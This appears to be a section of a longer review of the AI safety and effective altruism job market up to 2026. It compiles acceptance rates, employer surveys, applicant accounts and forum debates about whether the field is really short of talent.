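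A CEA staff member replied that none of the finalists for the product manager job had ever held that title, and that some people who seemed well suited had declined to apply. CEA later advertised for another product manager on job boards outside the movement and attracted 113 applicants, which would halve the acceptance rate even though its standard had hardly changed. Another commenter suggested that both sides could be right, because CEA's jobs were very hard to get, even for people with impressive résumés, and CEA also struggled to find people with experience of the particular role.

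Another commenter explained why an acceptance rate is a poor guide to how many people end up without work. If 50 people with a skill all apply for the only five jobs that need it, each employer accepts 2 per cent of applicants and 45 people get no job. With 50 such jobs, each employer still accepts 2 per cent, but everybody finds work. A product manager rejected by CEA could look elsewhere in the technology industry, but someone who wanted to work only on AI safety was in a much smaller market.

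### A fellowship that took more people than it planned

Nearly half the applications to the Existential Risk Alliance's 2023 summer fellowship were for work on AI. The fellowship trains young researchers through a supervised project on a threat to humanity's future, and is not a permanent job. According to *Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023), 556 people submitted 631 applications, including 167 for AI governance and 127 for technical AI safety. The organisers interviewed 80 people and accepted 31, or 5 per cent of applications. They did not publish acceptance rates for each field.

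The organisers had planned to take about 20 people, but the applications were so good that they added remote places for applicants they could not host in person. This is better evidence of a surplus than the acceptance rate, because the organisers found 11 more people they wanted as soon as they made room. Charity Entrepreneurship, by contrast, could not fill its places in 2019.

The application was supposed to take no more than two hours. Of the successful applicants, 17 reported how long they had spent; one spent 20 hours, and the average was 6.8. If all 631 applications took that average, they took about 4,300 hours in total, or nearly 140 hours for each place. OscarD called the two-hour guidance a mistake and recommended a somewhat shorter form, perhaps with a second stage for stronger candidates.

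### Marius Hobbhahn on both sides of the table

In late summer 2022, Marius Hobbhahn was doing a doctorate in machine learning and had read widely about AI safety. He knew the field was supposed to need researchers, so he expected to find a job easily. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, he recalls reaching the final stage at several organisations but receiving no offer. This was a few months before FTX failed, so the collapse cannot explain his rejections.

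Hobbhahn had planned more carefully than many applicants. He intended to do independent research if everyone rejected him, and applied only to the five or six organisations he preferred to that. He estimated a 5 to 20 per cent chance of an offer from each and about a 50 per cent chance of at least one.

Hobbhahn then founded Apollo Research, which looks for signs that AI systems are deceiving people, and carried out perhaps 70 to 100 interviews in 2023. Although Apollo was new, it received many strong applications. From this and conversations with other employers, he concluded that AI safety had "way more good applicants than positions". He guessed that most technology companies working on safety received over 100 applications per post. He wrote that employers in other industries expect to spend the first few months training a new employee, while AI safety organisations could choose people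 who were useful almost from the first day, partly because programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, had already trained them.

In 2020 Todd said that anyone above a certain level of skill could usually get a job in technical AI safety. Hobbhahn's case counts against this, because organisations rejected him when he would soon be able to run a research group. He thought they had made the right choice each time, and he often knew the person who got the offer and considered them a clearly better fit. If he is right, the field had more suitable people than posts, and he wanted more organisations to make use of them.

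Hobbhahn's confidence in the selection process is less convincing, because an employer sees how the people it hires turn out but rarely learns how the others would have done. He argued that it is very hard to pass for a good machine learning engineer in a well-designed interview. But he originally wrote that rejection without an interview means "You clearly aren't there yet". A commenter who selected participants for MATS objected that judging people by their CVs is extremely unreliable. The commenter had set applicants a ten-hour task and accepted many who looked mediocre on paper. Hobbhahn then softened the wording to "You might not be there yet" and added the objection to his post.

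He advised applicants to do the kind of work they wanted to be hired for and to publish it. He imagined two candidates for a job in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Both have about five years of relevant education, but one has also finished a three-month interpretability project with public code. The employer can inspect that person's work and see that they finish projects, so the three-month project may decide who gets the job. Publishing work, like sending more applications, improves one person's chances but doesn't create more jobs.

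### A better question for employers

In the surveys of 2017 and 2018, leaders had estimated what it would cost to lose someone they already employed. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked about a vacancy instead. The 25 respondents were attending the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who lead work on building the movement, so their answers are not about AI safety jobs. They said how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first in a typical hiring round, and how much would make up for leaving the post empty. They also said how much the movement would need to receive to make up for not gaining a person with the same potential.

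| Average answer | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the post instead of leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Someone with the same potential joining the movement | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

Rethink Priorities values the runner-up at about $190,000 for a junior post and $995,000 for a senior one. At both levels, the first choice's advantage over the runner-up is about a third of the value of filling the post.

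The responses are weak evidence that acceptable runners-up were harder to find for senior posts than for junior ones. If a senior post had only one acceptable candidate, hiring that person instead of the runner-up would be worth almost as much as filling the post, because the runner-up would be little better than nobody. The medians differ slightly in this direction. The typical leader valued filling a junior post at about five times the first choice's advantage over the runner-up, and filling a senior post at about four times. The averages don't show this pattern, and there were few respondents.

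Senior and junior hiring differ more clearly in their stakes. An employer loses about five times as much from a senior vacancy as from a junior one, and the ratio is about the same when it has to settle for its second choice. Leaders could therefore care much more about finding senior people even if the runners-up were equally good at both levels. They also rated leadership and strategy as the most valuable skills to recruit over the next five years, at 6.8 out of 7 on average.

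For junior posts, the median value of the runner-up was only $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be close to the cost of hiring someone. So if the first choice turns down a junior job, an employer may reasonably leave it empty or advertise again, even though a competent person wanted it.

These figures are much lower than those from 2018. The first choice's advantage is about a twelfth of the 2018 average for losing a junior employee, and about a sixteenth of the average for losing a senior one. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, but most of the change is in the direction one would expect when the question allows for a replacement.

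The new question also has weaknesses. It assumes that a second choice exists, so it cannot detect the worst shortages. Respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, and two said afterwards that they had felt rushed. Answers to the questions about hires typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and a few large answers raise the averages.

The last row of the table may explain why the movement kept recruiting people while its employers rejected so many. Leaders thought a new member with the potential of a typical junior hire was worth about 23 times as much to the movement as a first-choice junior applicant was to a single employer. But that figure covers a whole career and assumes the person is good enough to be hired, so it doesn't apply to a recruit who spends years failing to get a job.

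Money was again a concern for these organisations. Together they said they could use another $86 million over the following year before an extra dollar became less than half as cost-effective as it was then. They were asked to imagine a generous new funder, so the total may be inflated. Still, the median organisation gave a figure of $5 million, which suggests that it had room for more funding.

### What job seekers reported

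In *Thank You For Your Time* (2024), Michaels reports on a survey, run in August and September 2023, of 91 people looking for jobs at EA organisations or similar employers, and on interviews with 19 of them. Of the 84 who described how they felt about their search, 75 expressed negative feelings such as stress, frustration and hopelessness, and only five expressed anything positive. Some respondents were interested in AI safety, but the study gives no separate results for them.

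Michaels found respondents through online groups for effective altruists and job seekers, where people who had quickly found work were less likely to see the survey. The 89 per cent with negative feelings therefore describes people in the middle of a search. Michaels suspected that job hunting is hard on people everywhere. She regretted not asking about nationality, gender or ethnicity.

In the interviews, several people called the hiring process a "black box". Employers listed the stages but did not explain how they chose between candidates, and those who gave feedback mostly sent compliments. Some jobs described as entry-level asked for a doctorate or ten years of experience. One person applied from a computer at work because they had no reliable one at home. Another was suspicious when an employer advertised a job again after hundreds of people had applied, though this may have an innocent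 explanation, since leaders put a low value on junior runners-up.

Interviewees also wanted support organisations to stop recommending operations jobs so strongly, because these seemed to be the most competitive. In 2018, operations had been one of the skills EA leaders requested most. The advice had apparently continued after the shortage ended, as Todd had warned could happen within a couple of years.

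An applicant who used the name Ávila looked mainly for junior AI safety jobs and internships. Ávila's *On failing to get EA jobs* reports 18 rejections, mostly in the first round, and some discouraging remarks from employers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI said it could take only 20 of 600 applicants, and a representative of GovAI, which researches AI governance, said its programme was so competitive that applying was probably not worthwhile. By June 2024 Ávila had about nine more rejections and three acceptances, a success rate of roughly one in ten.

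Ávila did not blame employers for the rejections but did suggest improvements:

- Start with a short form, and ask for long answers or tests only from people who get further.
- Finish selection earlier in the year, so that students can make other plans.
- State clearly which citizenships and work permits are acceptable.
- Pay for work tests, and offer a sentence of feedback to those who want it.
- Publish statistics about the people who succeeded in earlier rounds.

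In *Reflections on some experiences in EA*, NatKiilu (2024) describes enjoying hiring tests as a young woman early in her career in Africa. She found it much harder to answer questions such as why she wanted the job.

Ávila's suggestion that employers disclose statistics, such as the share of successful applicants with doctorates, led to a long argument. A commenter replied that many EA employers give a doctorate no weight, and that the figure would put off suitable people without one. Others thought the figure would help applicants estimate their chances even if the degree itself made no difference.

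Which side is right depends on the share of all applicants who have doctorates. Suppose an employer hires 2 per cent of applicants and more than half of those hired have doctorates. If more than half of the applicants also have doctorates, the degree may make no difference to anyone's chances. If only one applicant in nine has a doctorate, those who do have about a 10 per cent chance and everyone else has about a 1 per cent chance. Applicants cannot tell which case applies if the employer publishes only the share of hires with doctorates.

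## The AI safety job market in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the usual way into AI safety research was a short supervised fellowship such as MATS. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what the field had published about hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships during the year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to data that the review's author had not yet published in spring 2026 and that was apparently still unpublished in early October. The author had worked in AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on material from a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS.

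Unlike most of the evidence from 2018, these figures are about AI safety rather than EA organisations in general. But the number of fellows is weak evidence of how many people the field can employ after their fellowships.

### How MATS chose 126 people from 2,203

The most detailed figures come from MATS itself. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers its summer 2026 fellowship.

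| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model first removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest. For the empirical track, which drew three quarters of applicants, research skills counted for 50 per cent of the score, technical skills for 35 per cent and soft skills for 15 per cent. The scoring stage removed the most people, 1,187, or about 60 per cent of those remaining. Mentors and their teams then ranked fewer than a quarter of the 804 people who were left. The spring review reports that staff at such programmes are usually sceptical of letting AI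 judge CVs, so MATS may be unusual in this.

The scoring penalized applicants from other fields. MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. If two applicants each scored 80 out of 100 on everything before this adjustment, the one with relevant experience would keep a total of 80, while the one from a distant field would drop to 64.

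The figures also give a rough idea of how many suitable people missed out. There were about 17 applicants for each offer, but mentors ranked only 189 people, or 1.5 for each offer. The 63 ranked applicants who didn't get offers went on a waiting list. Mentors may have stopped ranking once they had enough names, so the true number of suitable applicants per offer could be higher, though it was probably still much lower than 17.

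Acceptance rates at other programmes vary widely. An applicant's account, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (December 2025), puts the rate at about 18 per cent for SPAR, a part-time programme. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship in London, estimates its rate at roughly 3.5 per cent. Its 2026 call for applications, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, gives 1 to 5 per cent for similar programmes.

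Programme places have increased along with applications. Pivotal had 15 places in 2024 and 38 in 2025, and one of its organisers guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had stayed about the same for two years. MATS moved to three fellowships a year with a ten-week programme that began on 28 September, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026). It also added a track for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow.

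Yet the spring review found that many fellowships left places unfilled. They may have run out of applicants who met their standard, or they may have set the standard too high. The review warned that programmes might be losing good people, because assessors with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each and even the best selection methods predict performance only moderately well.

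The most recent evidence is *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), a forum post by someone who had been rejected several times, updated on 9 September. It compared rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and reported that there were still far more applicants than places. Almost every letter told people to apply again, and nearly half recommended the introductory courses run by BlueDot, a training nonprofit. That recommendation is frustrating for applicants who have already taken all the courses. ML4Good, which runs training camps, had seven versions of its letter, including one for people who narrowly missed out and one inviting overqualified applicants to teach.

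### Where the fellows go

By spring 2026, Clay had traced 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. About 80 per cent of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety. Clay warned that this figure was rough, because he had judged by eye who counted as working in the field and had found people through their LinkedIn profiles. Someone who left the field soon after a fellowship may be less likely to list it.

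About 11 per cent of the 647 had gone on to another fellowship. For ERA, the Cambridge programme that accepted 31 people in 2023, the figure was 20 per cent. People may take a second fellowship because they need six months of training rather than three, or because they cannot find a job, and Clay's data do not show which.

Programmes' own reports are less informative about jobs. Pivotal counts 129 alumni over seven cohorts and names about a dozen places they went, including the UK's AI Security Institute and DeepMind, but does not say how many found work. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and reports that over 65 per cent published work. Publishing is a good sign of research ability, but it does not show that a fellow found a paid job.

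Probably fewer than 80 per cent of the fellows who finish in 2026 can stay in AI safety. A forum commenter that year extrapolated from an earlier estimate to put the whole field at about 1,400 full-time workers. If 80 per cent of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows found jobs in AI safety, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people and more than double within a year. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thought 1,400 was too low, and some fellows will attend two programmes or already have jobs in the field. Even so, either AI safety is hiring at an extraordinary rate or many of the 2026 fellows will have to do something else. The spring review also suggests that the true share is below 80 per cent, particularly for short or remote programmes.

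### What 38 leaders wanted in 2025

In mid-2025, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who ran leading AI safety organisations. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, lists four kinds of people whom these employers had trouble finding:

- people who could be excellent chiefs of staff, which takes a mixture of skills in building an organisation
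- people with policy experience
- Mandarin speakers
- European citizens who know about AI

The list doesn't include machine learning researchers, whom 80,000 Hours had put first in 2018. Barnes doesn't say how many of the 38 named each group, so an entry could reflect a single employer's hard-to-fill vacancy.

Respondents thought that someone talented, or with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI safety from a BlueDot course or a fellowship to be hired, except in technical research. They thought one to three years of general policy experience was also plenty for policy jobs. They strongly advised applicants to publish their work, because employers need evidence that a person can do the job.

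Barnes found the answers encouraging and told readers, "You don't need 10+ years or a niche skill set to meaningfully contribute." The advice on experience supports this claim better than his list does. The list includes European citizens who know about AI and people who could run an organisation as its chief of staff. Few people fit the first description, and even fewer fit the second.

The spring 2026 review reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of sources, though some of its entries rest on very little.

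| Kind of work | Supply and demand in spring 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Many junior researchers, too few people to supervise them | Interviews with hiring managers |
| Information security | Strong demand and very few training programmes | Analysis of job advertisements |
| Policy and governance | Apparent need for political experience, or for technical and policy skills together | Mostly old or unpublished |
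| Operations and field-building | Hundreds of applicants for many jobs, almost none of whom satisfy the employer | Interviews and anecdotes |
| Grantmaking | Only 30 to 60 grantmakers in the world | One grantmaker's estimate |
| Leading or founding organisations | Probably a shortage | Anecdotes only |

The review's account of research hiring relies on interviews by John Teichman of MATS. He concluded that employers had become extremely selective because experienced researchers were scarce. An organisation with nobody free to supervise a beginner will hire only people who can work on their own. Progress in AI was also shifting demand towards senior people.

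In operations, employers wanted people who were both experienced and committed to the field, but mostly found "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". Fellowships had done little to help, because they selected for research skill. According to the review, generalists had no obvious way into the field except through personal connections. A commenter thought employers were looking in the wrong places, since people in the environmental movement alone have been building organisations and recruiting supporters for more than a century.

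### 69 openings in June 2026

Job advertisements also favour senior people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covered all 69 vacancies listed on 17 June by eight AI safety organisations whose hiring systems could be read automatically. Four of the jobs (about 6 per cent) were open to people early in their careers, and about 32 (46 per cent) had explicitly senior titles such as director or head of department.

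A job counted as open to beginners if its title included a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if the advertisement asked for no more than two years' experience. Only 11 of the 69 jobs stated a minimum number of years, and their median was four. The snapshot covers Anthropic's job board separately because most jobs there have nothing to do with safety, but the share open to beginners was nearly the same.

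The snapshot covers only eight organisations, a small part of the field, and leaves out any that do not publish their vacancies in a suitable form. Nearly half the jobs had neither an entry-level marker nor a senior title, so some may have suited a recent graduate. Employers also fill many jobs without advertising them. The snapshot's creator argues that this makes entry even harder than it looks, since many of these jobs are senior or go to people in the employer's network.

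A count taken on a single day also has a weakness with the opposite effect, because it overrepresents jobs that take longer to fill. If an organisation fills 12 junior and 12 senior jobs a year, and takes one month to fill each junior job and four to fill each senior one, it has on average one junior vacancy and four senior ones. Only 20 per cent of its open jobs are junior, although half its recruits are. Some of the "cliff" may therefore reflect how long senior jobs stay open, which would itself suggest that senior people are hard to find.

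The snapshot can't show how many beginners the eight organisations hire in a year. Somebody would have to repeat the snapshot every few weeks and follow each vacancy until it closed to find that out.

### A shortage of applicants, then 1,500 rejections to send

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who had managed Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round, was recruiting again for the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that it expected to give about $1 billion from its main donor to AI projects that year, and that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Coefficient Giving often hired fewer people than it had planned, and if a strong candidate turned it down, the post frequently stayed empty. It had extended the deadline to 24 May because of "insufficient applications".

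Later a forum user called schizoid rentoid posted what they described as the rejection email for these jobs. According to the email, Coefficient Giving had received over 1,500 applications and could advance only a fraction of them. The user concluded that the shortage was imaginary.

The email is second-hand, but it may be consistent with Muehlhauser's account. Many of the 1,500 may have applied after he extended the deadline, and a large number of applications can include very few suitable ones. To know whether the two accounts conflict, we would need to know how many people Coefficient Giving wanted to hire and how many it hired, and neither number is public. According to the email, the best candidates stood out for their previous involvement with AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, their good ideas for grants, and their clear reasoning about uncertainty in a short assignment. Applicants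 had been asking employers for this kind of information since 2018, although it would have helped them more before they applied.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who had sometimes made grants for another funder, complained about such appeals. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had earlier said that grantmakers needed to be relatively senior, perhaps with six or more years of experience. The commenter wrote that if this was so, the advertisement should say it, because otherwise thousands of clever people would apply and then learn that the employer was not looking for people like them. The commenter had stopped passing these appeals on to friends for that reason.

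Muehlhauser disagreed about seniority. He named four people his team had hired around the end of their studies, who had all directed large sums within 18 months. But he added that the team could take on only so many beginners before it needed more experienced managers. Hazell then explained that junior people could do the job, but that senior people were scarcer and that being bright and young was not enough.

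The commenter also asked why money should go unspent when five well-known organisations could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that a group might want money from other donors, might be waiting in his team's queue, or might have uses for the money that were good but below the funder's standard. His team also spent much of its time finding founders for new organisations, which is far slower than answering applications. New organisations create jobs, so if Muehlhauser is right, a shortage of a few dozen grantmakers is holding back the employers who might hire this year's fellows.

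### "Still talent-constrained"?

The old argument about the movement's message started again in 2025. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, Ball (2025) reported that she had applied for about 25 jobs since January, across EA in general and partly in animal welfare. Each had attracted hundreds of applicants, usually 300 to 400, and one at Open Philanthropy had attracted more than 1,200. She thought the movement should stop claiming that it lacked talent and stop urging people to apply even if they didn't meet the criteria. She warned that if the movement kept attracting people it could not employ, outsiders might begin to see it as a pyramid scheme.

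Staff from 80,000 Hours replied that the best-known employers were not typical. Their job board listed 715 vacancies, they said, and the movement had perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 people, too few for most of those jobs to have hundreds of applicants from within it. Ball answered that she had counted all applicants, including those from outside the movement. One staff member then said that five hiring rounds at 80,000 Hours had each drawn between 91 and 137 applicants. Another commenter guessed that over 800 of the 1,200 applications to Open Philanthropy were automated or careless.

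The most useful figures came from someone who worked on careers in animal advocacy. Their service published 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024. Employers had to re-advertise 18 per cent of the roughly 380 most important jobs, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. A second advertisement is much better evidence of a shortage than the number of applicants, although a very demanding employer would also have to advertise twice. No one has published the equivalent figure for AI safety.

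Ball also doubted that long hiring rounds were worthwhile, and some commenters agreed. One compared them with the SAT, the American university entrance test. The SAT has many carefully tested questions, yet measurement error alone can make two students' scores on one section differ by 40 points out of 800. A work test with a few questions and a subjective marker is probably less reliable, so the winner may be no better than the runner-up.

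Another forum post, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why people with excellent records still couldn't find jobs if the problems were so urgent. Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, said that applicants often had great credentials but lacked the skills or knowledge of the field that the job required. Barnes also said that a cause could need more people even though its organisations had too few managers to take them on.

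The person who had asked the question objected that in a real emergency, employers lower their requirements and train people, as technology companies did during the pandemic. If a lack of managers was the obstacle, they argued, funders should be paying for managers and training. This is a fair challenge, but a large technology company has plenty of experienced staff to train newcomers, while an AI safety group of ten people may have one or two.

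Another commenter compared the movement to a restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The commenter argued that people who drove across town will not feel better if the owner tells them the tacos really are delicious, but that the restaurant could keep advertising if it mentioned that there were only 50. A parent with a demanding job and limited time wrote that they would like to be told if employers could fill every post with recent graduates of elite universities.

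The strongest story on the other side came from a former employee of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Many people had told the employee they wanted to work there, so the employee offered an interview, with the flight paid, to anyone who scored well on one of the tests METR gives to AI systems, whatever their work history. As far as the employee could remember, nobody even claimed to have tried. The employee thought rejection rates were a poor guide to anyone's chances and advised people to look at what a particular job required.

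Schizoid rentoid objected that hardly anyone could have known about the offer, because it had appeared on a Twitter account with 418 followers. The former employee partly agreed, but pointed out that a badly advertised opening is a good opportunity for whoever finds it. Some people may also have tried the test, done badly and kept quiet. The episode is stronger evidence that employers and applicants fail to find each other than that few people were willing to do the work.

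### A web designer's six months

The way into AI safety was less clear for people who were not researchers. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes trying to move into the field. She had become worried about AI in late 2025, first about its effects on her own trade and then about the larger risks. Two career advice services told her that AI safety needed her skills, but she seldom saw those skills mentioned on job boards.

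She volunteered for two AI safety organisations, interviewing users and redesigning an events page for one and rebuilding the whole website for the other. She also took an introductory course, attended a conference in London and applied for a longer course, while treating her paid work as a side project. By 9 June 2026 she had some promising leads but no paid contract in the field. She was hopeful about her own prospects but thought few people would get that far, and she had heard rumours of organisations exploiting newcomers who were willing to work for free.

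Many of the replies came from people in the same position. One had been unemployed for 15 months and had spent more than six of those months looking for operations work at organisations with a social mission. Another had over 20 years of experience in communications, some of it at AI safety organisations, and had seen no sign of the supposed shortage. People who had found work quickly had little reason to reply, as with the 2019 post about 20 applications. One commenter suspected that the field was selecting people who could withstand a long period of uncertainty instead of those who could contribute most.

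Someone else suggested that people stop saying the field was short of generalists and say it was short of highly skilled ones. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, asked how a job advertisement could make that distinction. If he put "senior" in the title, talented young people would not apply. Asking for people who could do a certain task would mostly test their confidence, and asking for people who had already done it would exclude anyone who could learn. Recommendations from people he trusted worked well but kept him within his own circle.

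West also doubted the common advice to write in public, which Marais had received repeatedly. He thought applicants should show they could do the job they wanted, which for most jobs does not involve writing essays. Marais's two websites seem to meet this standard, but she had to build them without pay.

### The odds at an ordinary employer

Competition was fierce outside AI safety too. Semafor's *Some job seekers have worse odds than Harvard applicants* (2026) reports that Deel, a payroll company with 7,000 employees, received 1.3 million applications in 2025 and hired 2,900 people, or about one for every 448 applications. The acceptance rate at MATS was about 25 times as high. Deel expected nearly twice as many applications in 2026.

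The comparison mostly reflects how easy it has become to apply for an ordinary job. Someone can send Deel a CV in minutes, and Deel uses AI to reject most applicants. The applicant who described the winter fellowships spent 22 hours applying to MATS alone and did not get an offer. The general form took four hours, applications to particular mentors took 13, a coding test took two and a work test took three.

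If everyone at each stage of the summer 2026 process spent as long as this person did on the form, the mentor applications and the work test, applicants spent a total of roughly 165 hours for every offer. If an application to Deel takes 15 minutes, its applicants spent about 112 hours for every job. The fellowship had much better odds but may still have taken more of people's time per offer, and the position lasts only a few months. Applicants can reuse some of the work, since other fellowships ask similar questions.

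### What applicants can learn about their chances

Some programmes now publish the odds of acceptance. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, by Pivotal's staff, includes a calculator for the expected value of applying. It multiplies the chance of acceptance by how much better the fellowship would be than the applicant's alternative, subtracts the value of the time spent applying, and adds £10 for what the applicant learns.

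One of Pivotal's examples is an undergraduate with a 2 per cent chance of getting the fellowship. It would pay her £7,500 and she values its other benefits at £8,000, but she would give up £3,000 from a part-time job. The application takes four hours, which she values at £80.

0.02 × (£7,500 + £8,000 − £3,000) − £80 + £10 = £180

So she should apply, even if her chance were only 0.6 per cent. A professional with a 10 per cent chance may do worse, because he has more to lose. If he would give up £16,000 in salary, values the other benefits at £10,000 and spends three hours worth £180, he loses £20.

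The calculation depends on applicants guessing their own chance of success, which is what they find hardest to judge. It also counts only the benefit to the applicant and leaves out replaceability, the fact that whoever wins a place usually takes it from someone else.

An applicant who had been put off by the low odds replied that the model was based on the assumption that people would otherwise be relaxing. The applicant said many people were already sending as many applications as they could manage, so applying to Pivotal meant not applying to a programme that might be easier to enter. The applicant also expected that a small group would have good chances and most people almost none. Pivotal's organiser thought the calculator could account for most of this if people set a high enough value on their time. The applicant was still unsure but said they might apply anyway.

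80,000 Hours has been less explicit about competition in its recent advice. Barnes's newsletter of September 2025, which goes to over 500,000 subscribers, directs readers to more than 300 AI safety jobs and a page of training opportunities, but gives no acceptance rates or applicant numbers. Barnes tells readers that they "often just need to be agentic and willing to skill up". He did call jobs at EA organisations "very competitive" and recommend looking elsewhere, but he did so in a reply in a forum comment thread. In 2019 the organisation told readers of its old survey articles that an application to an EA employer had less than a 10 per cent chance of success.
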